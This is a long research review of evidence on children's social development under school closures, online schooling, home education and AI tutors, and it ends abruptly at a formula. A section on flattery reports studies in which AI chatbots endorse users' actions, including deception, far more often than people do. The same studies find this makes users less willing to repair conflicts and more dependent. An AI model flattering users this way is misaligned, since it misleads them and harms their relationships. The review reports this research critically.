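In England, some primary school year groups went back for the last six weeks before the 2020 summer holiday and others stayed at home. The Nuffield Foundation's *School closures hit children’s mental health hard* reports that emotional and behavioural difficulties rose among primary pupils generally, but rose more among those who stayed at home. Both groups' well-being improved only slightly after schools reopened in September.

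Parents of young children also reported more trouble than parents of teenagers. In February 2021, IFS, a British economics research institute, and University College London asked parents about behaviour such as worrying, losing confidence and having tantrums. Social and emotional skills had worsened over the year for 52% of children aged 4 to 7, compared with 42% of those aged 12 to 15. These figures are less reliable than the German ones, because parents had to remember how their child behaved a year earlier, and some children get worse in any year.

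Studies from the United States and Finland complicate the pattern by age. For *The Association Between School Closures and Child Mental Health During COVID-19*, Hawrilenko, Kroshus and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,324 American adults with school-age children. They found only a small link between closures and worse mental health in children, which was stronger for older children and poorer families. *School and class closures and adolescent mental health* covers tens of thousands of students in Finland aged 13 to 16 in the following school year. Those whose school or class had closed had 1.2 to 1.3 times the odds of daily health complaints. Teenagers were evidently affected too, and age may matter less than a child's circumstances at home.

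Follow-ups of young children are more reassuring. For *Impact of Covid-19 on Children's Language, Educational and Socioemotional Skills*, Bowyer-Crane, Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues (2023) collected questionnaires from school staff about English children in their first three years of school, with between 548 and 675 questionnaires at each of three points in 2022 and 2023. Each time, about 80% of the children scored as expected for their age, and the average score did not differ significantly from the pre-pandemic norm. The children had more emotional difficulties than the norm but were also more helpful and kind. By the summer of 2023, they had fewer problems with other children.

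After three years, social skills appeared to have suffered less than many had feared, according to the University of Sheffield's *New National Study Reveals ‘Mixed Legacy’ of Pandemic on Early Childhood Development*. Writing suffered more, and the share of seven-year-olds who met the expected standard fell by 10 percentage points.

Many of these children were of nursery age in 2020, so they had missed playgroups rather than lessons. Teachers who had just seen several difficult classes may also have rated these children more generously. Still, the results suggest that most young children can recover socially from some months apart once they are back with others, though they provide much less evidence about children who never go back.

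### Bullying during remote schooling

School closures were a relief for some children. *The COVID-19 Pandemic Disrupted Both School Bullying and Cyberbullying* (Bacher-Hicks, Goodman and colleagues) tracked how often Americans searched Google for information about bullying. In 2019, 20% of American high school students reported being bullied at school in the past year, and 16% reported being bullied online.

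Searches are an odd way to measure bullying, so the researchers first checked them against better evidence. Before the pandemic, searches rose and fell with the school calendar and were more common in states where more students reported bullying. The researchers then used the usual pattern for each month and the trend over previous years to predict how many searches there would have been without the pandemic, and compared that prediction with the actual number.

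In the spring of 2020, online searches for school bullying and cyberbullying were about 30% to 35% below predicted levels. Over the full year to February 2021, searches for school bullying were 33% below prediction and searches for cyberbullying were 27% below, according to Education Week (2022). Searches stayed lowest where more schools remained fully remote and partly recovered where students returned to classrooms.

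The fall in cyberbullying is surprising, since children were spending far more time online. Perhaps much online cruelty continues quarrels that begin at school. But other data show a smaller change. In a Canadian survey that Bacher-Hicks and colleagues cite, cyberbullying fell less than in-person bullying, and in a 2021 national American survey it hardly changed. Search data also don't show who searched or why, and a parent whose child is safe at home has less reason to look up bullying, even if the child is getting cruel messages.

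Bullying also fell in schools that had reopened. One of the researchers suggests in Boston University's *Bullying Fell during the Pandemic* that this was because students had less unstructured time, when bullying tends to happen. If so, a school that moved its lessons to software but kept the same breaks and corridors would do little for a bullied child. Better supervision at break might do more, without ending shared lessons.

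### Suicide and the school calendar

Hansen, Sabia and Schaller (2024), in *In-Person Schooling and Youth Suicide*, found a similar pattern in suicide rates. From 1990 to 2019, rates among Americans aged 12 to 18 fell in the summer and rose when school resumed. The rise came in August in counties where school starts early that month, and in September where it starts later. Rates among people aged 19 to 25, most of whom had left school, stayed roughly flat through the year.

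The usual June fall in youth suicides came in March in 2020, when schools closed. To study reopening, the researchers estimated how many people were at schools in each county from anonymous smartphone location data. A return to full in-person schooling raised the youth suicide rate by 12% to 18%, even after the researchers adjusted for COVID-19 deaths, the local economy and visits to restaurants and bars. It had no detectable effect on the suicide rate among young adults.

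The youth suicide rate in 2019 was about 7 per 100,000, so an increase of this size amounts to roughly one more death a year per 100,000 young people. The increase may not last a full year, because the difference between counties was largest in the first four months after reopening and then disappeared. Suicide has many causes, and county-level results cannot explain any one death or predict the risk to a particular child.

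Hansen and colleagues consider bullying a likely part of the explanation, since searches about it also rose as schools reopened. The effect was, if anything, larger for younger students, which makes high-stakes exams a less likely cause. It was also about the same on weekdays and weekends, so parental supervision probably doesn't explain it. But returning to school changes many other things at once, and the researchers could not observe which students were being bullied.

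These findings are compatible with the German ones. A closure might make most students somewhat lonelier and sadder while removing a small number from serious danger, which would lower both average well-being and the suicide rate. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues cite research by Brodeur and others that found more loneliness during the pandemic but less stress and suicidal thinking.

Not every survey found that the average student did worse. *The impact of COVID-19 related lockdown measures on self-reported psychopathology* compared 324 adolescents in Germany before the first lockdown with 324 similar ones after it began. It found no increase in depression or emotional problems, and conduct problems fell. The sample was fairly affluent, so it probably included few of the crowded homes where Felfe and colleagues found the most harm. In Sweden, older secondary students who switched to remote lessons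 sought less mental health care relative to younger ones who stayed in school. Felfe and colleagues warn that this could mean either that the older students had fewer problems or that fewer adults noticed them.

### Full-time online schools

Families have used full-time online schools since long before the pandemic. Most American research on them concerns online charter schools. The best-known results come from a 2015 study by CREDO, a research centre at Stanford University, which compared the progress of online charter students with that of similar students in ordinary public schools. Education Next's *Online Charters Mostly Don’t Work* reports that the typical result for online students was 0.25 standard deviations lower in mathematics and 0.10 lower in reading.

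CREDO also expressed these gaps as 180 and 72 fewer days of learning. An American school year has about 180 days, so the first figure sounds as if students learned no mathematics at all. The same gap moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 40th, which is a serious loss but doesn't suggest that the student learned nothing all year.

Both conversions treat one SD as 720 days of school (180 ÷ 0.25, or 72 ÷ 0.10). A single conversion rate is doubtful because children's scores rise much faster in the first years of school than in the last, so the SD figures are safer to use. Camilli (2025), in *The "Days of Learning" Metric for Educational Evaluation*, also disputes the logic of the measure in CREDO's later national study of charter schools and proposes another way to report results.

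Education Week (2015) reported that the country's largest for-profit operator of online charters called the data outdated and the method questionable, while the head of the national association of charter authorizers acknowledged that such results had no place in American schooling. CREDO cautioned that some online schools do much better than the average. CREDO's *A Closer Look* (2024) argues that officials will need to hold online charters to account differently from schools with buildings.

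THE Journal's *Online Charter School Students Lag Behind Peers in Math and Reading* (2015) reports that a third of the online charters in the 2015 research offered only self-paced instruction. That is close in format to fully individualized AI tutoring, but the software of the time adapted far less to each child, so the low scores are a poor forecast of what a good tutor could teach in 2026. They are more useful as a warning about supervision, because a ten-year-old at home has to start work and keep at it without a teacher in the room or classmates doing the same.

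CREDO's comparisons also don't show why each family chose an online school. Two students with the same test scores may look alike in the data even if one switched because her family moved and the other because he was ill or afraid to go to school. If the second student falls behind, the online school may not be the cause.

Test scores are relevant to online students' friendships because a child who learns slowly alone may need the afternoon to catch up, which leaves less time for friends. But scores do not measure whether students have friends or feel they belong. An online school can also enrol students from all over a state, so two children who like each other on screen may live too far apart to meet.

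### Home-educated children as adults

Home education has the longest follow-ups of the three. Chen, Hinton and VanderWeele (2021), in *School types in adolescence and subsequent health and well-being in young adulthood*, studied about 12,000 children of American nurses. The children reported what type of school they attended in 1999, when they were 14 or 15 on average. The researchers compared them on 30 outcomes in their mid-twenties, adjusting for factors such as family income, religious attendance and earlier depressive symptoms.

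| Outcome in young adulthood | Home-educated compared with public school students |
|---|---|
| Volunteering | 0.33 SD more often |
| Forgiving others | 0.31 SD more |
| Attending religious services at least weekly | 51% more likely |
| Having a college degree | 23% less likely |
| Probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 73% more likely, though possibly by chance |
| Life satisfaction, depressive symptoms, marriage, community engagement | No clear difference |

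The first four differences in the table remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes, but the PTSD difference does not. If the PTSD difference is real, it may have been caused by experiences at the school the child left. Some parents withdraw children because of bullying, which Chen and colleagues did not measure.

Only 187 of the participants who reported a school type were home-educated, and their families were unusual. Of these students, 86% attended religious services at least weekly, compared with 53% of public school students, and 63% ate dinner with their family every day, compared with 40%. Their mothers were less than half as likely to have a job. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but they calculate that an unmeasured trait could explain the whole difference in volunteering if it roughly doubled the likelihood of both home education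 and volunteering. Having parents who raise their children to serve others might be such a trait.

Generosity and forgiveness also differ from the social skills that Piaget and Sullivan had in mind, since someone who volunteers every weekend may still dread a room full of strangers. A 1992 study by Shyer gives more direct evidence, and Hamlin and Cheng (2020), in *Homeschooling, social isolation, and life trajectories*, describe it as one of the most compelling studies. Shyer matched 70 children aged 8 to 10 who had always learned at home with 70 who had always gone to public school, and filmed them playing and working together. Independent observers saw more prosocial behaviour among the home-educated children. The study is old and small, but unlike most research on home education, it does not rely on parents' assessments of their own children.

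Medlin's review *Homeschooling and the Question of Socialization Revisited* (2013) concluded that home-educated children tend to have better friendships and better relationships with parents and other adults than children at conventional schools do. The evidence on how the children saw their own social skills was less clear. Hamlin and Cheng consider much of this literature weak because some studies recruited families at home-education conventions or through advocacy groups.

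### Clubs, co-ops and parents who make an effort

Hamlin and Cheng avoided such groups and interviewed 31 adults who had spent at least a year in home education. They also asked participants to suggest people who had struggled socially. Even so, 28 of the 31 said they had not felt isolated.

Most participants had seen other children regularly. Twenty-four had belonged to a co-op, a group of families who share lessons that one parent may be unable to teach, such as science or a foreign language. Some co-ops held proms and ran sports teams. Other participants had joined scout troops, orchestras or clubs at the local high school, or had worked beside adults as apprentices in the afternoons. One of them, who had joined a school's Model United Nations, said, "[I] did have to go out of my way to do that".

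Parents usually organized much of their children's contact with other children. In two cases they made little effort to do so, and both of those participants felt isolated. Three people who were home-educated through high school thought a local school might have suited them better. Some had socialized often, but mainly with others of their own religion. Several felt "culture shock" when they moved from home education to university or work. Nearly all seemed to be managing well when interviewed.

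The researchers also analysed a survey of 140 formerly home-educated adults. College attendance, income, divorce and well-being did not differ significantly between those taught at home for 10 to 12 years and those taught at home for one or two, but the sample was so small that a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

Hamlin and Cheng excluded anyone who had received most of their education from a virtual school, which limits how far their interview findings apply to AI tutoring. They studied children whose parents taught them or found other people to do it. A parent who buys software so that a child can work without help may also have less time to drive the child to orchestra practice.

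Newer results are more mixed. *Diverse Outcomes for a Diverse Population* (Cheng and Watson, 2025) used a 2023 survey of 2,350 Americans aged 24 to 39, of whom 181 had been home educated for at least a year. Those who had been home educated for eight or more years reported the most life satisfaction and the fewest symptoms of depression and anxiety, and were the most likely to be married. But 27% of them had a bachelor's degree, compared with 46% of people who had never been home educated, and 26% were not working, compared with 17%.

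Adults who had been home-educated for three to seven years had the lowest rate of full-time work, at 48%. Perhaps more of them had switched between home and school because something had gone wrong in one of them. But each of the three home-educated groups had only about 60 people, and Cheng and Watson do not claim that home education caused any of the differences.

In an earlier round of the same survey, in 2018, adults from religious home-educating families reported having fewer people they could confide in and were more likely to name a relative as the person closest to them. This fits the interviews, in which people described small, close circles, often centred on family.

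### Why the results disagree

Students in Germany became less happy with each extra week away from school, but Americans who were home educated for eight or more years report better mental health than those who were never home educated, so time away from classmates cannot by itself explain both findings.

Choice probably explains part of the difference. German 11-year-olds had no choice about staying at home, but many of Hamlin and Cheng's participants went to school when they wanted a wider social life, usually with their parents' support. Sometimes one child went to school while a brother or sister stayed at home.

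This sorting can make long periods of home education look better than they are. Suppose 100 children start home education, and half are happy and half lonely. If 40 of the lonely ones go to school within two years, 50 of the 60 who remain, or 83%, are happy. A survey of adults who were home educated for eight years would then find mostly contented people, even though home education had suited only half of those who tried it.

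Social contact outside school probably matters too. Lockdowns cut children off from clubs, teams and friends' houses as well as school, whereas home-educating families have years to build a social life around a co-op or a church. The two isolated interview participants were educated at home without that social life. Two people are very little evidence, and parents who arrange no company for a child may neglect other things too. Still, their experience fits the view in Harris and in Bukowski and colleagues that children can meet in many places besides school.

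The effect of duration is harder to judge because no study here followed a large group of children who spent years alone with little other contact. The young English children had a few months of disruption and then went back to crowded classrooms. The adults who had been educated at home for many years had usually had company. A child who worked alone at home from age 6 to 15 and saw few other children would resemble neither group.

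The evidence on age is weaker. The German effects were greatest at 11, an age when Sullivan thought a close friend matters most, and some interviewees began wanting to go to school in their middle and high school years. But the American closure survey found more harm among older children. Sullivan's theory is also only one possible explanation for the German result, because an 11-year-old in lockdown was probably less free than a 16-year-old to go out and meet a friend.

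Families who buy an AI tutoring platform for home use can cancel it if their child becomes lonely, but a child whose school district assigns the software may be unable to stop using it. A company that measured social skills only among children whose families kept its program might therefore find no harm, even if the same program made many children lonelier in a district that assigned it.

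## Trials, interviews and surveys of AI tutors and chatbots

A trial that assigns AI tutors by lottery avoids the problem of families who quit, because researchers can still follow the children who stop using the software. Several such trials exist, but nearly all measured only learning. Most of the evidence on how AI affects contact between people comes from interviews with university students, surveys, and experiments on adults who use chatbots.

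### Learning gains in three trials

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, report what they believe is the largest and longest experiment with an AI tutor in public schools. The experiment covered 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. In each school, a lottery picked one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, an online practice site, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The other grades carried on as before. The students were behind in mathematics and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight with a teacher or specialist. Khanmigo appeared in a chat window beside the exercises and gave hints and asked questions without giving answers.

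The program raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD) over a school year. Students who took part throughout the second year gained an estimated 0.14 SD, enough to move a student in the middle of a group of 100 past five or six others. Khan Academy produces gains of about this size without AI, so the AI tutor may have added little.

Both outcomes the researchers chose in advance were mathematics tests, although these sessions would have been a good place to study contact between students. A teacher with six students can ask one to explain a fraction to another, whereas each student in the Khanmigo grades worked through individually chosen exercises. Attendance was 94% in both groups, so the program changed what students did in the sessions but not how often they came. Any social effect might still have been small, because teachers in the other grades often used practice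 software too. In those grades' sessions, four of the 18 schools used only software, ten combined it with other work, and four used none.

A smaller trial compared an AI tutor with human ones. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) studied 165 students aged 13 to 15 answering mathematics questions online at five British secondary schools. Students who got the first question on a topic wrong received either a prewritten hint or a text chat with a tutor. Each chat was randomly assigned either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM, an AI model trained for teaching, which drafted messages for a human tutor to approve.

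After a chat with LearnLM, students answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. The advantage over human tutors could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 1.4 percentage points worse to 12.4 points better.

The trial did not measure friendships or belonging, but the human tutors' corrections show where LearnLM handled students badly. Tutors changed about a quarter of its messages. Of these changes, 44% adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience, and about 20% adjusted the tone. One tutor missed being able to greet a student she had already helped with "Oh Sarah, it's you again." LearnLM had no record of earlier chats, though later AI tutors could keep one.

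According to Oreopoulos and Low, the platform presented the tutor to students as human. The trial therefore shows little about how teenagers relate to a tutor they know is a machine. It also compared one private chat with another, so it could not show what students gain from working with classmates.

The Harvard physics trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025) comes closer to that comparison. As Oreopoulos and Low describe it, undergraduates took two lessons in random order, one in a well-designed active-learning class, where students work on problems instead of just listening, and one with an AI tutor built for the course. Students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor, according to a test given immediately afterwards. They also reported feeling more engaged with it than in class.

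This result counts against the assumption that students always find discussion with their peers more absorbing than an AI tutor. It is weak evidence about social development because the participants were adults who used the tutor for one lesson and still had classmates the rest of the time. A student can also find a lesson absorbing without practicing how to deal with other people.

### Outcomes that few researchers measure

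These three trials are typical. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review by Stanford University researchers, examined 818 papers collected by October 2025 and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. About 35% of the 20 measured mathematics skills, and only three (15%) measured a social or emotional outcome, a category that includes self-awareness, self-regulation and empathy. A paper could therefore fall into this category without measuring whether students made or lost friends.

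Fourteen of the 20 papers studied students' own use of AI, seven in universities and seven in high schools. None involved primary school children, though Piaget thought children start learning to settle disputes as equals at that age. Most of the tools were chatbots that talked to one student at a time. Fesler and colleagues note that causal studies have not yet examined uses of AI that build on the social side of learning.

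The review also left out older tutoring software, which chooses exercises but cannot hold a conversation. Alpha's platform worked much like that software in 2025, so the review might have missed a good study of Alpha's students even if one had existed.

Convenience probably explains part of the gap. The Tennessee schools already tested every student in mathematics three times a year, so Oreopoulos and Low could use the district's scores. Schools rarely keep equally regular records of who helps whom or who eats lunch alone.

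### Why light use hides both benefits and harms

Almost all the Tennessee students tried Khanmigo, but few used it much. For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low had records of every message from 563 students. The median student sent a message on a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages contained little thought:

| What students sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
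|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer, or similar | 12.6% |
| Something off-task, such as small talk or a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The last row suggests that few students treated Khanmigo as company. The records don't show what students who ignored the tutor did when they were stuck. They may have asked the teacher or a classmate, or guessed.

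In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window for its AI tutor, Khanmigo, open automatically, but students sent no more messages than before. Khan Academy's leaders have acknowledged that for most students the tutor was "a non-event". Use of another AI tutor was also low. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which students used it for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although they were expected to complete two 30-minute sessions.

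A trial in which students hardly use a tutor cannot show how much good or harm heavier use would do. In the second year, students in the Khanmigo grades practised on Khan Academy for 10.8 hours on average, or about 1% of a school year of roughly 1,000 hours. If working alone for a whole school year lowered a child's social skills by 0.5 SD, and the harm grew evenly with time, 10.8 hours would lower them by about 0.005 SD. For mathematics, the second-year results could reliably detect only effects of about 0.08 SD or more. With similar precision for social skills, the harm would have to be about 15 times larger to be reliably detected.

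A survey that found no change in these students' friendships would be poor evidence that Alpha's timetable is safe, because Alpha's students spend as many hours on their software in four or five mornings.

Time at the screen and conversation with the tutor could also harm children in different ways. Silently completing 40 exercises keeps a child from talking to classmates. An hour of chatting with the tutor does the same, and may also lead the child to expect other people to be as patient as the tutor. The Tennessee students did little of either, but they practised far more than they chatted. Students might use tutors more if the tutors spoke, remembered them and started conversations, which would make the benefits and harms easier to detect.

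### When classmates stop helping each other

AI can reduce contact between students even when the school keeps all its shared lessons. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American universities. Thirteen said that help from other students now often came through AI.

One woman who had never used AI said that when she asked friends for a push in the right direction, they sent her code that ChatGPT had written. Another student said that when someone admits to struggling, the response is "Oh, just ChatGPT that instead." A third admitted to pasting friends' questions into ChatGPT and sending back the answers. The friends were grateful, but the student felt "I did nothing" rather than feeling useful. Fuligni and colleagues found that young adults who feel needed tend to report better well-being.

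Eleven of the 17 had noticed effects on their learning community, such as more isolation. Online chat groups for their courses, where students used to ask about homework, had gone quiet. Older students said that beginners asked them fewer questions, so beginners also miss advice they wouldn't have known to ask for, such as how to improve a résumé.

Asking a person for help takes some skill. One student said you have to read people's tone and notice whether they are in a rush, whereas with ChatGPT "you don't have to be polite". A shy student may be glad to avoid this, but will get less practice at it. But AI also made programming less frustrating and more enjoyable for one man, who used to spend whole evenings stuck on a problem.

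Hou and colleagues call the changes anecdotal. They asked every student whether AI had affected their interactions with other students, which can lead people to look for an effect. Some students saw more change in others than in themselves. One man said his peers had become "less social" and asked each other fewer questions, but that he had changed "only a little bit". The students were all adults in a field where ChatGPT can do much of the homework, so the same shift could be weaker among ten-year-olds doing a hands-on project, such as building a model volcano.

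An experiment with adults gives better evidence of cause. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Of these users, 84% said they used AI most often for productivity, so most were not mainly looking for company.

People who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for a day. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The two-week group also saw more people in person and spent more time socializing. Many said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. The group was still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again.

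These adults had more company without AI, although AI could in principle give people more time for friends by speeding up their work, as 2 Hour Learning promises for its students' afternoons. Unlike Alpha's students, they had no workshops organized for them in the time AI saved. They also knew what they were giving up, and anyone who drops a habit for two weeks may look for other things to do, so some of the effect could come from taking a break rather than from losing AI in particular.

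If AI makes classmates less willing to help each other, it also affects students who don't use it, which can mislead researchers. Suppose a school gives AI tutors to half the children in a class. A girl without one asks the boy beside her how to start a problem, and he tells her to wait until she can ask a computer. If help declines about equally for children with and without tutors, a researcher comparing the two groups would find no difference, even though both now get less help from classmates. Assigning whole grades instead of individual children, as Oreopoulos and Low did, avoids most of this problem.

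### Students, teachers and school software

Surveys reach far more students than interviews can, but they record opinions, and people can be wrong about causes. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit that campaigns for digital rights, surveyed roughly 1,000 students, 800 teachers and 1,000 parents about the 2024–25 school year. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports that half of the students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher.

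| Number of ways students said their school used AI | Felt less connected to their teacher | Would rather work with AI than a teacher when they don't understand something |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 46% | 25% |
| Two or three | 48% | 38% |
| Four to six | 56% | 52% |

Among students whose schools hardly used AI in class, 46% had this feeling, only 10 percentage points fewer than in the schools that used it most. Classroom use is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Many students were probably giving a general opinion of AI rather than describing their own experience.

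The last column changes much more. Using AI at school may teach students to prefer it when they are stuck. Alternatively, schools with overstretched teachers may adopt more AI, and their students may turn to it because no adult has time for them. A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations.

Looking ahead, 47% of teachers and 50% of parents feared that regular conversations with AI would replace students' relationships with one another. More of them, 61% of teachers and 57% of parents, worried about skills such as empathy and resolving conflicts. The questions were about chatting with AI in general, so the answers may have little to do with a program that teaches fractions.

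More than half of teachers also said that AI gave them more time to deal directly with students. Students could still feel less connected, because a teacher with less paperwork may have longer conversations with the students who come to her while others stop coming and ask a chatbot instead. Teachers who used AI in more ways were more likely to report such benefits, perhaps because they used it well or because they already liked it.

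The survey also shows that schools cannot easily separate tutors from companions. Of the students who had personal conversations with AI, 31% did so on a device or program that their school had provided. A school that buys a chat-based mathematics tutor may also be giving students a chatbot they can talk to about personal matters, such as a breakup. In the same survey, 42% of students said that they or a friend had used AI as a friend or companion. That figure exaggerates how common this is, because one boy with an AI companion and ten friends who know about it could produce eleven yes answers.

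### Flattery and the effort of being understood

When students talk to a program about their lives, how it responds matters. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* adds that participants became less likely to apologize and more convinced that they were right.

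In the quarrel over the cardboard bridge, Ben apologized because he needed Maya back. If he had first told a flattering chatbot that Maya's plan was stupid, it might have agreed with him, and he might have kept waiting for her to apologize.

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 592 American adults discussed a personal problem with either a flattering or a neutral AI, then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who talked to the flattering AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (by 0.18 SD). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 SD).

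These were expectations after one conversation. To study longer use, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it 12 times in three weeks. People with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. This difference of 0.20 standard deviations would move a person in the middle of a group of 100 down about eight places.

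Over three weeks, flattery changed how Ibrahim's participants felt about other people's company, but not how much time they spent with others. Zhao and colleagues did find a change in time spent with others, perhaps because their participants gave up AI assistants completely, while Ibrahim's had a dozen conversations and otherwise could live as usual.

In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a flattering AI did not make people put more blame on the other person in a conflict or make them worse at seeing that person's side. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that flattery makes people less willing to repair a conflict. Perhaps people who are told they did nothing wrong can still see the other side but feel less need to act on it.

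Both groups of researchers used random assignment, so they can attribute the differences to flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues' main results compare a flattering AI with a neutral one, so they do not show that chatbots in general have these effects. The researchers chose topics on which bad advice could do damage, such as whether to end a friendship. All of the participants in Ibrahim's experiments were adults, and a nine-year-old might be more easily flattered or might forget the conversation sooner.

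Khanmigo asks for reasons, which makes it closer to the challenging AI than to the flattering one. But users given a choice may not pick that style. When 500 adults tried all three kinds without knowing which was which, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but did not rate its advice as more useful. A company that lets children pick their tutor's personality, or needs them to keep coming back, may end up selling a tutor that flatters them.

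### AI companions and loneliness

Young people who use AI as a friend are lonelier than those who don't, according to a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

The Gallup survey cannot show whether AI made respondents lonely, because it would have recorded them as lonely users of AI whether the loneliness or the chatbot came first. A 15-year-old who has just moved to a new town may start talking to a chatbot because she knows nobody. Another may stay in with a chatbot on Saturdays until his friends stop inviting him.

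*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), published in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that the study's answer to whether chatbots make people less lonely is "a pretty clear no", and the headline adds that they make people lonelier. The headline's causal claim is too strong because participants decided for themselves how much to use a chatbot, and something else, such as a slowly failing marriage, could have increased both chatbot use and loneliness over the year.

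AI companions don't seem to have replaced friends for most young people. In Gallup's survey, about 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if all of the remaining 7% used AI companions, 26 of every 33 companion users would still have such a friendship. Those friendships could still be weaker than they would otherwise have been, and an online survey may miss some of the most isolated people.

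Young people with strong in-person friendships were also lonely less often, but strong online-only friendships made no comparable difference. If this pattern is causal, an online school would do little for a lonely child by adding more video calls with classmates who live hours away.

Gallup also found that young people who had none of the kinds of friendship it asked about often had no trusted adult outside the family, even when the analysis accounted for how well they got on with their parents. Friendless teenagers may find it hard to get close to adults too, so the lack of a trusted adult may not be the cause of their friendlessness. But the finding fits Sullivan's idea that an adult outside the family can do some of what a close friend does. For many children that adult is a teacher, and a school that uses software to teach has to decide whether to give its teachers more time for such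 children or employ fewer teachers.

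## How much contact different timetables remove

The more contact with other children a lesson included, the more an AI tutor removes by replacing it. In most classrooms that researchers have observed, children spent far more time listening or working alone than working together.

### How children spend the school day

For a 2007 study, Pianta and colleagues observed about 1,000 American children in more than 2,500 first-, third- and fifth-grade classrooms. Teachers lectured to the whole class or set individual seatwork about 90% of the time (University of Virginia, 2007). They taught in small groups less than 10% of the time in all three grades, and 7% in fifth grade.

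NIEER, an American institute for research on early education, found a similar pattern from kindergarten to third grade (NIEER, 2017). Children spent 70% of the day in whole-class teaching followed by individual work, and another 15% moving or waiting between activities. The remaining 15%, less than an hour, included small groups led by a teacher and activities children chose, so only part of it was work with classmates.

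Engel, Jacob and colleagues recorded 82 full days in kindergarten classrooms, minute by minute, between 2015 and 2019 (*Kindergarten in a Large Urban District*). The school day averaged 365 minutes. The table leaves out some of that time, such as art, music and moving between rooms.

| Average minutes a day | Lower-income schools | Higher-income schools |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-class teaching in core subjects | 101 | 81 |
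| Working alone in core subjects | 42 | 32 |
| Small groups in core subjects | 12 | 14 |
| Activity centers, often with a choice of activity | 2 | 33 |
| Meals | 47 | 32 |
| Outdoors | 7 | 18 |

The higher-income figures come from only 17 days at eight schools, so the comparison is tentative. If it holds more widely, software that took over the whole day would remove half an hour in activity centers for children at richer schools. Children at poorer schools already spend almost no time in activity centers, but they also have less time outdoors to make up for other losses.

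Older students in other countries also listen more than they collaborate. Bell, Castellano and Klieme analysed videos of mathematics lessons from eight countries and regions for the OECD, dividing each lesson into eight-minute segments. Whole-class teaching appeared in more than 88% of segments everywhere, while pairs or small groups appeared in fewer than 22%. In Shanghai and the Chilean schools, students almost never sat in pairs or groups. Individual work varied much more, from 22% of segments in Colombia to 84% in England.

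Individual classrooms can differ widely from the average. *Teachers' use of class time and student achievement* (Burgess, Rawal and Taylor, 2022) draws on nearly 2,700 visits to mathematics and English classes at secondary schools in England. Open discussion filled most or all of the visit in more than a third of classes, but was rare or absent in a quarter. Students scored higher in English when they spent more time working and talking with classmates, and higher in mathematics when they spent more time on individual practice. Judged by exam results alone, mathematics looks safer to move to software than English.

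These studies classify what the teacher organized, so they miss informal contact such as whispering or borrowing a ruler. For *High-Resolution Measurements of Face-to-Face Contact Patterns in a Primary School* (2011), Stehlé, Voirin and colleagues gave 232 children at a school in Lyon, France, badges that detected when two children faced each other within about a metre and a half. Each child spent an average of 176 minutes a day in such contact, about three-quarters of it with classmates. Time with classmates built up steadily through the day, only slightly faster during the morning and afternoon breaks, while time with children from other classes increased mainly at lunch.

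Most of these contacts were brief. Contacts of at least a minute added up to 65 minutes a day. The badges could not distinguish a conversation from two children facing each other in silence. The school also had a two-hour lunch break, far longer than most schools have.

Breaks are short in many places and have been getting shorter. Baines (2023), in *School breaktimes and the well-being of children and young people*, reports that English children aged 7 to 11 had 75 minutes of breaks a day in 2017, including time to eat, down from 83 in 1995. American elementary schools with regular recess schedule an average of 27 minutes, according to the CDC (2019), and Education Week found little evidence of built-in recess by high school. Finnish students get 75 minutes, according to Brookings.

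In the English surveys, 86% of pupils said they liked breaks because they could be with friends. The share who saw friends outside school less than once a week rose from 15% in 2006 to 31% in 2017. For many of those children, breaks may be the main chance to talk to a friend in person.

### Counting what a child loses

A simple account subtracts the contact that a new timetable restores from the contact it removes:

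Net loss = (minutes removed × quality) − (minutes restored × quality)

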